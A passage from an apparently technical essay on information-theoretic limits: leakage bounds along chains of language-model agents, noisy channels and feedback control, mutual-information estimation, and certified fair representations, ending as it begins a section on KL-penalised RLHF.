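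Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, argues that models which keep reworking their own output lose touch with the evidence. Let E be the evidence, O₀ the first output and Oₜ the output after t further rounds. If each round sees only the previous output, the data-processing inequality gives

I(E;Oₜ₊₁) ≤ I(E;Oₜ)

Shin lists four conditions, but the proof needs only two: evidence is supplied only at the start, and each step depends only on the previous output. The other two are that every step uses the same model parameters and that the participants are treated symmetrically. So different models taking turns would face the same limit, as Shin recognises.

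The inequality is correct, but its scope is narrower than the paper suggests. Shin extends it conditionally to a single model's chain of thought and predicts that longer reasoning will increase the loss. But a language model normally computes each new word from the prompt and everything it has written so far. If the evidence is in the prompt, the model has access to it at every step, so Shin's condition fails. Even without the evidence, a model that still has access to its first output has lost none of the information in that output.

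The theorem's further claim, that a round strictly loses information whenever it merges different outputs into one, is wrong in general. If two outputs differ only in phrasing, and the phrasing has nothing to do with the evidence, merging them loses no information about the evidence.

The experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to check 300 scientific claims. Shin scored each output by how well the evidence supported the individual statements in it:

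| Procedure | Accuracy | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.588 | 0.349 |
| Debate with pressure to conform | 0.517 | 0.200 |
| Debate reduced to a majority vote | 0.536 | 0.006 |
| Self-questioning without new evidence | 0.353 | 0.308 |
| Questioning with evidence at each round | 0.482 | 0.343 |

Debate weakened the support for the models' statements. But the score used to measure that support does not estimate I(E;O), as Shin acknowledges, so these results can't confirm the theorem. A majority vote outputs little more than a verdict, so there is almost nothing to score. Self-questioning without new evidence kept most of the support, so a closed procedure doesn't always cause a large loss. Consulting the evidence at each round restored the score but did not bring accuracy back to that of a direct answer.

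Even where the theorem applies, further computation can improve answers, because a model needs information in a form it can use. For example, the number 3,599 determines its prime factors, so no later step can add Shannon information about them. But a model that first writes 3,599 = 60² − 1² can easily read off the factors, 59 and 61. Similarly, the title of a published study may completely identify its findings, but if a model's first output gives only the title, a reader still benefits if the model then recalls the findings from its training.

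AlphaZero, which Finzi and colleagues discuss, reached superhuman strength at chess using only the rules and games against itself. The rules already determined which moves were good, but finding them took an enormous amount of computation. But no amount of computation helps when the answer depends on a fact missing from the input, such as the date of a contract.

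## Several stages, shared inputs and feedback

In the examples so far, the bound applied to one stage, and later stages mostly just processed its output. Large systems often have many stages, which different teams build and check separately. Even if every team caps the leak from its own stage, the whole system can leak far more than the sum of the caps when stages share an input. Feedback raises further problems that a cap in bits does not address.

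### A masked bit

The birthday encoder is an example of a masked bit, M = S XOR K, where S is a secret bit and K is an independent fair coin flip. Neither M nor K alone contains any information about S, but a later stage that receives both can recover S exactly.

An auditor therefore can't rely on testing messages one at a time, or in any group smaller than the full set. For example, suppose nine messages are independent fair coin flips and a tenth is the XOR of S with all nine. Any nine of the ten messages are independent of S, but all ten together reveal it. Cryptographers use this construction to share a secret among people who must all cooperate to read it.

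Donald Hobson used the same idea to object to Wentworth's claim that a radio leak is safe if it has zero mutual information with a device's internal signals. In his example, any two of the radio leak, the device's electricity use and its private key are independent, but anyone who knows the first two can work out the key. Hobson also points out, correctly, that any two variables that carry information are dependent given some third variable, but this matters only if the adversary can observe the third variable. The radio leak is safe if the electricity use stays hidden, but if the adversary can read the electricity meter, a cap on the radio leak alone doesn't guarantee that the key stays secret.

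The repair is to condition on everything else that later stages can see. Call it W. If a later stage computes Ŷ from Z, W and fresh randomness, the data-processing inequality gives

I(S;Ŷ) ≤ I(S;Z,W) = I(S;W) + I(S;Z|W)

For the masked bit, the right side is 0 + 1 = 1 bit, which is correct. Both terms are needed, because if W already contains S, then I(S;Z|W) is zero for every Z.

It is hard to know what W will contain, for instance when a vendor combines the bank's representation with data that nobody has collected yet. Limiting the message's length avoids this problem. A message of n bits can add at most n bits of information about S, whatever else the reader knows, because I(S;Z|W) ≤ H(Z) ≤ n. This cap is crude, but it holds for any mask.

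### Chains of language-model agents

Some systems split a request among several language models, called agents, that each do one step and pass a message to the next. In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) study how much such a chain reveals about its agents' private data, such as internal policies or confidential records. Agent i receives the previous message Oᵢ₋₁, a public input Dᵢ and a secret Sᵢ, and produces the message Oᵢ. The adversary sees only the final message, Oₙ.

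Their theorem assumes that the secrets are independent and that each message reveals at most εᵢ bits about the agent's own secret. It then bounds the total leak:

I(Oₙ; S₁,…,Sₙ) ≤ Σ 2^(n−i) · εᵢ

For five agents at 0.1 bits each, the bound is 1.6 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.1 bits. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that leaks grow exponentially along the chain and that the earliest agents need the strictest limits.

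The doubling arises because the proof adds the agents' secrets in order from the first, each conditional on those before it. It therefore has to bound I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ|S₁,…,Sᵢ₋₁), which can exceed εᵢ because earlier secrets can act as masks. To allow for this, the proof adds a bound on everything the previous message reveals about earlier secrets, so the running total can double at each agent before εᵢ is added.

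Starting from the last agent avoids the doubling. Suppose that the public inputs are fixed and that each agent uses its own fresh randomness. By the chain rule,

I(Oₙ; S₁,…,Sₙ) = I(Oₙ;Sₙ) + I(Oₙ; S₁,…,Sₙ₋₁|Sₙ)

The first term on the right is at most εₙ. In the other term we already know Sₙ, so the earlier secrets can affect Oₙ only through Oₙ₋₁, and the data-processing inequality gives

I(Oₙ; S₁,…,Sₙ₋₁|Sₙ) ≤ I(Oₙ₋₁; S₁,…,Sₙ₋₁|Sₙ) = I(Oₙ₋₁; S₁,…,Sₙ₋₁)

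We can drop Sₙ in the last step because it is independent of the other secrets and no earlier agent sees it. What remains is the total leak of a chain with one agent fewer. Repeating the argument down to the first agent gives

I(Oₙ; S₁,…,Sₙ) ≤ Σ εᵢ

The bound for five agents is now 0.5 bits instead of 3.1, and for ten agents it is 1 bit instead of 102.3. No general bound can be lower than the plain sum, because five agents leak exactly 0.5 bits if each forwards everything it receives and also reveals its own secret bit in one run out of ten. So under these assumptions leaks are not amplified, and a leak by the first agent adds no more to the total than a leak by the last.

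Both bounds fail if the agents share a random public input. Let D be a fair coin that two agents can see. The first outputs S₁ XOR D, and the second XORs that message with D and outputs the result. Neither message reveals anything about the secret of the agent that wrote it, so both bounds are zero, even though the final message is S₁.

This example does not contradict the theorem as stated, because the theorem requires each message to depend on the past only through the previous message, and the shared coin violates that condition. But the paper's rule for how agents produce messages allows the coin, since it gives every agent a public input Dᵢ without requiring these inputs to be fixed or independent of one another. The proof in the appendix then leaves Dᵢ out and treats each message as depending only on the previous message and the agent's own secret. This matters in practice because several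 agents may well read the same user request or the same documents.

Conditioning on the public inputs again repairs the bound. Let D be all the public inputs together, and suppose the secrets are independent of D. The backward argument then works if we condition on D at every step, and the total leak is at most Σ I(Oᵢ;Sᵢ|D). For the shared coin, the first agent's term is 1 bit, so an auditor who measured leaks this way would detect the leak.

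Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained chains of two to five agents on medical and financial questions and on a privacy benchmark. The agents were open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. One version of the training added a penalty on each agent's estimated leak about its own secret. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on medical questions, the results were:

| Agents | Training | Average local leak | Attacks that failed | Harmless questions answered correctly |
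|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.49 | 42% | 95% |
| 2 | With penalty | 0.06 | 81% | 89% |
| 5 | Ordinary | 1.05 | 21% | 87% |
| 5 | With penalty | 0.14 | 70% | 81% |

The penalty made attacks much less successful and reduced accuracy moderately. But the rise from 0.49 to 1.05 is weak evidence for the theorem, although the paper presents it as the predicted amplification. The theorem bounds the leak from the final message, given the local leaks. It doesn't explain why the local leaks themselves were larger in longer chains, as the table shows.

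If the estimates were exact and the public inputs fixed, the five agents trained with the penalty would leak at most 5 · 0.14 = 0.70 in total. The published bound would allow 4.3 if all five leaked equally.

### How noise reduces information

Adding up caps can overstate the total leak if later stages are noisy, because noise destroys some of the information that reaches them. The data-processing inequality says only that information cannot increase. A strong data-processing inequality says by how much it must fall:

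I(S;Y) ≤ η · I(S;X)

Here η is the contraction coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the stage that turns X into Y. The inequality holds for every S that reaches Y only through X. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey what researchers know about such coefficients. For a stage that flips a bit with probability δ,

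η = (1 − 2δ)²

If δ is 10%, η is 0.64. After ten such stages in a row, at most 0.64¹⁰ = 0.012 bits of an initial bit remain. (The exact figure for a fair bit is 0.0083.)

Total variation shrinks as well. A stage multiplies it by at most the stage's Dobrushin coefficient, which is the largest total variation between the stage's output distributions for any two inputs. For the bit-flipping stage, the coefficient is 1 − 2δ = 0.8. A scoring model that copies the noisy encoder's bit but flips it 10% of the time therefore has an approval gap of at most 40 points, compared with 50 for a perfect copy. After ten such stages, the gap is at most 5.4 points.

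Most trained networks do not benefit from this contraction. A deterministic stage with more than one output has a Dobrushin coefficient of 1, and Polyanskiy and Wu report that the coefficient for information is then 1 too. A language model that samples its words at random is noisy, but its coefficient is still close to 1 if two very different prompts can lead to output distributions that hardly overlap. To rely on contraction, a designer generally has to add noise or know how unreliable the hardware is.

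Sending copies through separate stages also reduces the loss of information. If a fair bit goes through two such stages, each with a 10% chance of flipping it, a reader who sees both outputs gets 0.74 bits, compared with 0.53 from one output. Polyanskiy and Wu show how to bound the loss in any such network, using a method from Evans and Schulman. They delete each stage at random with probability 1 − η and calculate the chance that some path still connects the source to the output. That chance is a contraction coefficient for the whole network, and in this example it is 1 − 0.36² = 0.87.

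Wentworth considers chains of unlimited length in *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Information about the original message cannot increase or fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. Late stages therefore lose almost nothing, and any information that survives must lie in features that they pass on almost perfectly, such as the length of the message.

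Those features may be spread over many copies. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a third, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ, then cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Individual strings become less accurate with each generation, but the average length of each generation stays within about σ of the original. A commenter called the theorem's mathematics "pretty tautological", since part of the theorem is that information cannot keep falling forever. The theorem also gives no rate of loss, so a designer can learn little from it about a system with five stages.

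Capacity, the most information a noisy stage can carry under any distribution of its inputs, is easier to combine across stages. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) applies it to a receiver whose own circuits make errors. If each operation flips a bit 11% of the time, its capacity is 0.5 bits, so 1,000 operations can supply at most 500 bits to the final estimate. A protected side path that carries another 100 bits raises the limit to 600.

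Now suppose there is no side path and the designer gives half the operations to a decoder and half to an analyser that sees only the decoder's output. All the information must pass through both halves, and each can carry at most 250 bits, so the limit falls to 250. If the analyser can also read the raw signal, the limit returns to 500. Capacities in parallel add, while in series the smallest one sets the limit. Masks cannot break these limits, because a stage's capacity bounds what it can convey about anything, even to a reader with other knowledge, provided that knowledge does not include the stage's own noise.

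### Errors measured by distance

Another way to follow a chain is to measure how far each stage's output is from what it should be. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?*, use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A stage has Lipschitz constant L if its output distributions are never more than L times as far apart as its input distributions. If three stages add errors ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, the final error is at most

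ε₁ · L₂ · L₃ + ε₂ · L₃ + ε₃

Whether this is useful depends on the size of L. If every stage has L = ½ and adds an error of 0.01, the total error stays below 0.02 however long the chain is. If L = 2, an error of 0.01 in the first stage can grow to 0.08 three stages later and to about 10,000 twenty stages later.

Polyanskiy and Wu describe a similar use of contraction by Boyen and Koller, who studied programs that track a hidden state from noisy observations. To save computing time, such a program approximates the probability distribution over the hidden state at every step, and the errors could accumulate. But if the system's own randomness multiplies old errors by a factor η < 1 at each step, the total error is at most ε/(1 − η), where ε is the error added per step.

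Han and colleagues apply the distance method to agents that review scientific literature. In their worked example, a writing module scores 0.8 times the share of the required papers it receives, and a rival scores 0.5 times that share. The better writer's search stage finds only 20% of the papers, while the rival's finds 40%. The complete systems therefore score 0.16 and 0.20, and the rival wins by 0.04. If both writers received half of the papers, the better writer would win by 0.15. The comparison of complete systems is therefore wrong about the writers by 0.19. The bound on this error uses each writer's Lipschitz constant and the distance of its input from the common input of 50%:

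0.8 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.29

The bound exceeds the true error because it adds the effects of the two mismatches, which partly cancel. Han and colleagues declare a winner only if the observed gap is larger than this bound plus the sampling error. A gap of 0.04 is far too small, and testing the systems on more tasks would not change that.

They also compared seven published systems. A conventional statistical analysis found a winner in 14 of the 21 pairs. Their test excluded 11 pairs, including seven of those 14, because the two systems lacked matched inputs or the same underlying model. The top-ranked system was the only one given the bibliography of the review it was supposed to reproduce.

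The Lipschitz constants in this method apply only to the inputs that the benchmark produces, so the guarantee holds only on average for that benchmark. Cut-offs are another problem, because no finite Lipschitz constant limits the effect of a small error in a score near the cut-off. If a bank approves every score above ½, for example, a change from 0.499 to 0.501 reverses the decision. Han and colleagues add a separate allowance for such jumps.

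### Control over an unreliable channel

In a feedback loop, a system's output changes its next input, so an error can grow each time round. The standard model in control theory is a quantity X that drifts away from its target, such as the tilt of a balanced pole:

Xₜ₊₁ = λ · Xₜ + Uₜ + Wₜ

U is the controller's correction, W is a disturbance of limited size, and λ is greater than 1, so X grows exponentially if nobody corrects it. The controller learns about X only through a communication channel. At each step, the range of possible values widens by a factor of λ, plus the disturbance, and a message of R bits can divide it into 2^R parts. To stop the range from growing, the controller needs

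R > log λ

By the data-rate theorem, no controller can stabilise the system if the channel's capacity is below log λ bits per step, except in special cases with unusually structured disturbances.

A reliable channel above this rate can be enough to keep X near its target. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, by Sahai and Mitter, gives an example with λ = 1.5, which requires 0.58 bits per step, and disturbances of up to ½ in either direction. The controller receives one bit, the sign of X, and pushes by 1.5 in the opposite direction. If X is between 0 and 2, the next step takes it to between −½ and 3½, and the correction brings it back to between −2 and 2. The same holds for negative values, so one bit per step gives a per-input guarantee that an X starting within 2 of its target stays there forever, for any disturbances in this range.

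An unreliable channel can fail even if its capacity is infinite. Suppose each message gives the exact value of X, with unlimited precision, but gets lost with probability δ. When a message arrives, the controller cancels X completely, and only the new disturbance remains. When a message gets lost, X grows by a factor of λ. If the disturbances are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the mean square of X, written Q, follows

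Qₜ₊₁ = δ · λ² · Qₜ + σ²

With λ = 2, the factor δ · λ² is 4δ. At a loss rate of 20%, the factor is 0.8 and the mean square settles at 5σ². At 25%, the factor is 1, so the mean square rises by σ² at every step without limit. At higher loss rates, it grows exponentially. More precise messages can't help, since they are already perfect. Sahai and Mitter's example has λ = 1.5 and a loss rate of one half, which gives a factor of 9/8.

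The average size of X grows more slowly than its mean square. Its growth factor is δ · λ, so with λ = 2 and a loss rate of 30% the average size stays bounded, even though the mean square diverges. Long runs of lost messages are rare, but X becomes very large during them, and squaring gives those episodes more weight. As with the faulty log, whether the system is safe depends on how heavily the designer counts rare, severe failures.

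Sahai and Mitter therefore replace capacity with anytime capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry a stream of bits while the chance of an uncorrected error in bits at least d steps old falls at least as fast as 2^(−αd). They prove that, when the sender can see what the channel delivered, keeping the average of |X|^k bounded requires an anytime capacity of at least log λ bits per step at α = k · log λ. For λ = 2 and the mean square (k = 2), the channel must carry at least one bit per step, and errors must become at least four times rarer with each further step of delay. In the example with lost messages, the chance that none of the last d messages arrived is δ^d, which falls this fast only if δ is at most a quarter.

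The proof shows how to use a working controller to send a message encoded in the disturbances. To keep X small, the controller must cancel the disturbances' effect, so anyone who sees its corrections can decode the message. If X is rarely large, decoding errors must be rare too.

Sahai and Mitter also show that a channel that is good enough outside the feedback loop can fail inside it. Suppose a controller with a better channel keeps the mean square of X below some limit. A passive observer who receives the exact value half the time, and guesses zero otherwise, has a mean squared error of at most half that limit. The observer's mistakes do not affect X. If the controller relied on the observer's channel instead, the mean square of X would diverge when λ is 1.5, because each missed correction makes the next value larger.

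### Sensor limits for robots

The data-rate theorem concerns stability, but many robots have more specific tasks, such as crossing a room without a collision. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) bounds how well any controller can do such a task with a given sensor. For one decision with a reward between 0 and 1, it uses the same inequality that limited an attacker's success in PAC privacy. The robot's best average reward with and without the sensor replaces the attacker's chance of success with and without the output. The information that the sensor reading gives about the robot and its surroundings limits how far apart the two rewards can be. If a robot can succeed at most half the time without the sensor, and the sensor provides 0.1 bits, no controller can succeed more than about 68% of the time, however large its neural network is.

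Majumdar and colleagues simulated a robot that must choose one of ten paths past six randomly placed obstacles. Its depth sensor measures distance along several rays, with random errors. With five rays, no controller can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time. They estimated this limit from samples, so it holds with 95% confidence. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor succeeded about 86% of the time. The 50-ray sensor is therefore better for this task, and better software for the five-ray sensor could not fully make up the difference.

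A task may also need very little sensing. In a standard test problem, a robot must reach a goal on a line of five positions without stepping into lava. Moving left, then right, then right again reaches the goal from every starting point and earns an average reward of 3.425 over five steps. For a sensor that returns random positions, the calculated limit on reward is 3.5, only slightly above what a robot can achieve without using a sensor.

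For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues apply the one-step inequality at each step, working backwards from the last. The method requires a finite set of actions and considers every possible sequence of them, so the calculation soon becomes impractical for long tasks. It also requires an accurate model of the sensor. If the real sensor is more precise than modeled, a controller may exceed the supposed limit.

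Majumdar and colleagues also suggest that such limits on performance could protect a robot from an adversary who watches its movements. If those movements reveal little enough about the robot's internal state, the limit guarantees that no adversary can succeed often. As in Hobson's example, the calculation would have to include everything else the adversary can observe.

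## Measuring a bound or building it in

A cap on information guarantees something about the output only if the cap holds. So far we have mostly assumed that the bank knows I(S;Z). In practice, the bank can either estimate it from a sample of files or design the encoder so that the cap holds whatever the files contain.

### How much information a sample can prove

A vendor who wants to prove that Z carries a lot of information needs a large lower bound that holds with high confidence. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no method can get such a bound from a realistic number of samples without assuming something about the distribution.

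They begin with KL divergence, of which mutual information is a special case. Let P be a distribution we know and Q one we can only sample N times. Now mix a little of P into Q:

Q′ = (1 − 1/N) · Q + (1/N) · P

Q′ gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it, so D(P‖Q′) is at most ln N nats, and any larger value is wrong for Q′. N samples from Q′ have at least a one-in-four chance of containing nothing from the P part, in which case they are indistinguishable from samples from Q. So if a method may be wrong with probability at most δ, it can return more than ln N on samples from Q with probability at most 4δ.

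For a million samples, ln N is about 14 nats, or 20 bits. When we know neither distribution in advance, the theorem for mutual information itself gives a limit of 2 ln N + 5, or about 33 nats for the same N. Raising that limit by 10 bits requires 32 times as many samples.

Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, describe how encoders trained to maximise such a lower bound often capture only a few of the objects in a video and ignore the rest. Successive frames share more information when the scene contains more objects, but an encoder needs only a few of them to pick the true next frame from a random sample with confidence.

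Estimates without a guarantee can be more accurate. McAllester and Stratos estimate two entropies separately and subtract one from the other. In a test where the true mutual information was 106.3 nats, their method gave 104.2, while a popular contrastive method stopped at 4.85, the logarithm of its batch size of 128. Their estimate was 55 bits on pairs of English and German sentences and −2.6 bits on randomly shuffled pairs. Mutual information cannot be negative, and the second result illustrates that the estimate is not a bound in either direction.

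These limits matter for proving that mutual information is large, but the bank needs to prove that I(S;Z) is below a few thousandths of a bit.

### Why a cap needs an upper bound

MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator that Belghazi and colleagues published in 2018, trains a neural network f to maximise the right side of this inequality:

I(S;Z) ≥ E[f(S,Z)] − ln E[exp f(S,Z*)]

The first average is over real pairs, and the second is over pairs in which Z* comes from a different file than S. With exact averages, no choice of f can give a value above the true information, and the best choice reaches it. A high result can therefore be grounds for rejecting an encoder. A low result can't be used to certify a cap, because it may mean either that Z contains little about S or that training failed to find a good f. If the encoder included the applicant's sex in encrypted form, MINE would give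 a value of almost zero, although the true figure was 1 bit.

Even a high result may be an overestimate, because the second average may depend on rare, very large values of exp f that the sample misses. McAllester and Stratos found that the published proof of MINE's accuracy misapplies a standard inequality. The number of samples MINE needs grows exponentially with the range of f, rather than polynomially as originally claimed.

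No other method can give a useful high-confidence upper bound from samples alone if Z has too many possible values. Suppose Z is a single 64-bit number. One encoder ignores the file and picks a number at random. A second encoder's designer has secretly labelled every 64-bit number 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, and the encoder outputs a random number whose label equals S. The first encoder's output carries 0 bits about S, and the second's carries 1 bit. A million outputs almost certainly contain no repeats, and without repeats an auditor who lacks the list of labels cannot tell the encoders apart. A method that rarely understates the information must therefore usually report about 1 bit for both.

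If Z has few possible values, repeats are unavoidable and an upper bound becomes possible. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) first limits how far the observed frequencies can be from the true probabilities, and then how much the mutual information can change over that distance. In a test on 100,000 uses of a stage that flips a fair bit 10% of the time, where the true information is 0.531 bits, the simplest 95% interval runs from 0.38 to 0.69 bits. A version that makes more use of the observed frequencies runs from 0.516 to 0.551. For variables with infinitely many values, only the lower end of the interval remains valid. Sorting values into bins can lose information but not add any, so an upper limit for the binned variable may be too low for the original.

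With 100,000 files, the simplest interval has a margin of 0.15 bits on either side, so a bank that measured exactly zero bits would still have to allow for 0.15, and therefore for an approval gap of 45 points. Reducing the margin to 0.0072 bits, the cap for a 10-point gap, would take about 100 million files by the same formula. The proof needs so many files because it converts the question into bits and back. If Z is a single bit, the bank can instead compare how often it equals 1 in each group. With 100,000 files and equal groups, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.6 points.

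### Infinite information in deterministic networks

A further problem with capping the information about the whole file X is that I(X;Z) is usually infinite when X is continuous and a network computes Z from it without randomness. For example, let X be a random number between 0 and 1 and let Z = X. Each binary digit of Z reveals another bit of X, and Z has infinitely many digits. Halving Z shifts the digits by one place, so I(X;Z) is still infinite. Training can likewise change such a network's weights a great deal without changing I(X;Z).

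On a finite list of inputs, I(X;Z) is finite but no more useful. If a network gives 60,000 images 60,000 different representations, I(X;Z) is log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits, whether the network is trained or random. I(S;Z) stays finite, but it can be just as insensitive to the weights, as in the experiment with invertible encoders.

This caused a dispute about how neural networks learn. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks first fit their training data and then compress, losing information about the input, and they argued that compression helps networks do well on new data. They estimated the information by sorting each unit's activity into bins. In 2018, Saxe and colleagues found that compression appeared in units whose output levels off at both ends, but generally not in the more common rectified linear units, and that networks that did not compress could do equally well on new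 data. In 2019, Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that the true information in such networks is constant or infinite, so the reported changes came from the binning. They added noise inside the network to make the information finite, and traced the compression they saw to clustering, in which representations of similar inputs move closer together.

The estimate depends on the number of bins. If a unit's output is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimate is 6.6 bits with 100 bins and 10 bits with 1,000. If training then pushes half of the outputs into the lowest bin and half into the highest, the estimate falls to 1 bit. The next layer can still stretch out the values within each bin and recover everything, so the estimate does not limit what later layers can learn. It would limit them if the unit passed on only which bin its output fell into.

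### Caps that hold by construction

The simplest such cap is the limit on message length from the previous section. A code of k bits carries at most k bits of information about anything. This is a strong guarantee for a long secret. If a program has access to a random 128-bit key and can publish only 20 bits, an attacker's chance of guessing the key from the output is at most one in 2¹⁰⁸. But the limit doesn't help the bank, because a single bit is enough to reveal the applicant's sex.

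Adding randomness gives smaller caps. If the encoder outputs one bit and flips it 45% of the time, the output carries at most 0.0072 bits about anything, which is the cap for a 10-point gap. But the same limit applies to information about whether the applicant will repay.

Gaussian noise works in the same way for a list of numbers. The formula from PAC privacy limits the information in each number to ½ · log(1 + r) bits, where r is the signal-to-noise ratio (the mean square of the signal divided by the variance of the noise). If the noise is independent, the limits add up. For 512 numbers with a ratio of 0.01, the total is at most

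512 · ½ · log(1.01) = 3.7 bits

The designer can enforce the ratio by clipping every number before adding the noise. The cap then holds for every population of applicants and every choice of S, without any estimation.

Still, 3.7 bits is about 500 times the 0.0072-bit cap for a 10-point gap, and more than the 1 bit that S contains. A large gap is possible under this bound. Suppose the encoder shifts each of the 512 numbers by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, up for one group and down for the other. A scoring model that reads only one number can produce a gap of at most 8 points, but one that adds up all 512 can produce a gap of 98. Lowering the bound to 0.0072 bits would require noise with about 51,000 times the variance of the signal, or about 800 times if there were only eight numbers.

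The cap also depends on keeping the noise secret. A vendor who knows the starting value of the random-number generator can reproduce the noise and subtract it. If the bank encodes the same file 1,000 times with fresh noise, the vendor can in effect average the noise away, and the caps of 0.0072 bits each add up to 7.2 bits.

### Adding a statistical test to a noisy encoder

An encoder can also learn how much noise to add to each file. The average KL divergence between the distribution of Z for each file and a fixed reference distribution is then an upper bound on I(Z;X,S), the information that Z carries about the file and the protected attribute together. The designer knows both distributions, so they can calculate the divergence for any given file and need a sample only to estimate the average. This is possible, despite the example of the secretly labelled numbers, because the designer knows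 how the encoder works.

Luo, Hoag and Thomas use this bound in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*. Their method trains an encoder on one part of the data and tests it on files that it held back. It releases the encoder only if a 90% upper confidence limit on the average is below the cap, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". Its relatively poor predictions on the Adult data, where the cap was about 0.0044 nats, are partly due to the bound covering too much:

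I(Z;X,S) = I(Z;S) + I(X;Z|S)

The last term is the information Z carries about the file beyond the applicant's sex, which is mostly what the bank wants to keep. With the total capped at 0.0044 nats, Z can carry almost none of it.

They considered and rejected three narrower estimates of I(Z;S). One requires an optimal adversary, and another leaves out an unknown constant, which can make the cap impossible to meet. The third, from Gupta and colleagues, reuses the same files within a single calculation, and in their tests it tended to understate I(Z;S).

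### Certificates from a limited number of codes

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision tree as its encoder and does not use mutual information. The tree sorts applicants into a limited number of cells based on their files, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. The training rule favours splits that separate likely outcomes but keep the mix of groups in each cell even.

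With so few possible values of Z, the worst scoring rule is easy to describe. It approves everyone in the cells where one group is over-represented and refuses everyone else, so its approval gap equals the total variation between the groups. FARE bounds this gap in three steps:

1. From the training data, it estimates each group's share of the population, with a margin of error.
2. From a second set of files, it calculates an upper limit on each group's share of every cell.
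3. From a third set, it estimates how common each cell is, averages the limits accordingly and adds a margin for sampling error.

The chances of error in the three steps add up to 5%. The certificate requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the later classifier.

The number of cells matters because each one needs enough files. Suppose the bank knows that the groups are equally large, holds back 10,000 files for the second step and finds every cell perfectly balanced. With 10 cells, it can certify that the gap is at most about 9 points. With 1,000 cells and 10 files in each, that limit rises to about 92 points, which is almost worthless.

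On Heritage Health, with age as the protected attribute, a classifier trained on the output of one FARE encoder reached 79.3% accuracy with a measured gap of 26.2 points, against a certified limit of 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same output, half of them to make the gap as large as possible, and none exceeded the limit. Across the main experiments, FARE's best accuracy was at most 1.5 points below that of a classifier trained on the original data.

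That small loss applies to encoders with a loose certificate. In a further test, the researchers predicted five medical conditions that the encoder had not been trained for. They chose the most accurate classifier with a measured gap of at most 20 points, then the most accurate with a gap of at most 5. For three conditions, the stricter limit reduced the certificate from around 50 points to 12 and lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points. For the other two, accuracy hardly changed or fell by a point, but the certificates were still 57 and 43 points.

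### Testing with an adversary

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* rejects the mutual information bound as too loose and also drops the restriction to a few cells. The method trains an adversary to predict S from Z and measures the adversary's gap on held-back files. It releases the encoder if the upper confidence limit on that gap is below the maximum the bank has chosen.

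If the encoder fails, the method does not try another one on the same files. If each bad encoder had a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass in ten independent attempts would be about 65%.

In experiments on three datasets, the gap stayed below the chosen maximum in at least 90% of runs, as intended. The method nearly always returned an encoder. Its predictions tended to be more accurate than FARE's, especially for small gaps. FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the gap the user wanted.

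But the proof assumes the best possible adversary, and the experiments only approximate it by training a network. A weaker adversary gives only a lower bound on the worst gap, the same weakness MINE has. Holding back more files makes the estimate of that adversary's gap more precise, but doesn't limit the gap a better adversary could find. The rescaling test by Gupta and colleagues had already shown how easily a new adversary can succeed where the original one failed. The bank therefore has to choose between FARE's certificate, which is looser but covers every classifier, and a tighter one that depends on how well the adversary was trained.

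### Whether anyone can confirm zero

Wentworth gives the example of a device whose radio leak has zero mutual information with its internal signals. In the online argument that followed, one reader objected that engineers could never know this, because nobody can confirm zero from a finite sample and any physical connection between two parts of a device makes exactly zero implausible. The reader imagined tossing two independent fair coins three times each and getting heads, heads, tails from both. The mutual information estimated from those six tosses is 0.92 bits, although the true figure is zero.

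Wentworth replied that approximations are fine as long as they stay close everywhere, and that proxies cause trouble when they stop being close in new situations. The objector answered that a finite sample does not guarantee an approximation either. The objector is right about a device that engineers can observe only from outside, as the example of the secretly labelled numbers shows.

Other replies argued that a bound can be designed in. Nobody can write a program that decides, for every possible program, whether it will halt, but programmers still write programs that they know will halt. Similarly, an engineer can put a lead wall around the device that is thick enough to reduce leakage to zero within a tolerance, which is what "zero" means in engineering. The objector argued that programmers can read their code, while a physical device is a black box. But engineers know a good deal about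 how their hardware works, and a cap based on that knowledge doesn't require sampling the signals. It does require a complete list of the outputs, and another participant pointed out that a device may also leak through vibrations that nobody thought to include.

The tolerance must also account for how long the adversary can listen. Suppose the wall reduces the signal to a trillionth of the power of the background noise, and the adversary takes a billion samples a second, each with independent noise. By the Gaussian formula, each sample carries at most 7 · 10⁻¹³ bits, so the leak is at most 0.0007 bits per second. If the device replaces its 128-bit key every minute, it leaks at most 0.04 bits about each key. If it keeps the same key, then after about two days the cap no longer rules out a leak of all 128 bits.

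## Limits on how far training moves a model

A developer can also limit how far training changes a model. Suppose a firm has tested a language model at length and now wants better answers from it, so it uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, and the firm trains a reward model to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The firm then tunes the language model to produce answers with higher scores. The reward model is most reliable on answers like those people compared, so the firm usually adds a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original (the reference model).

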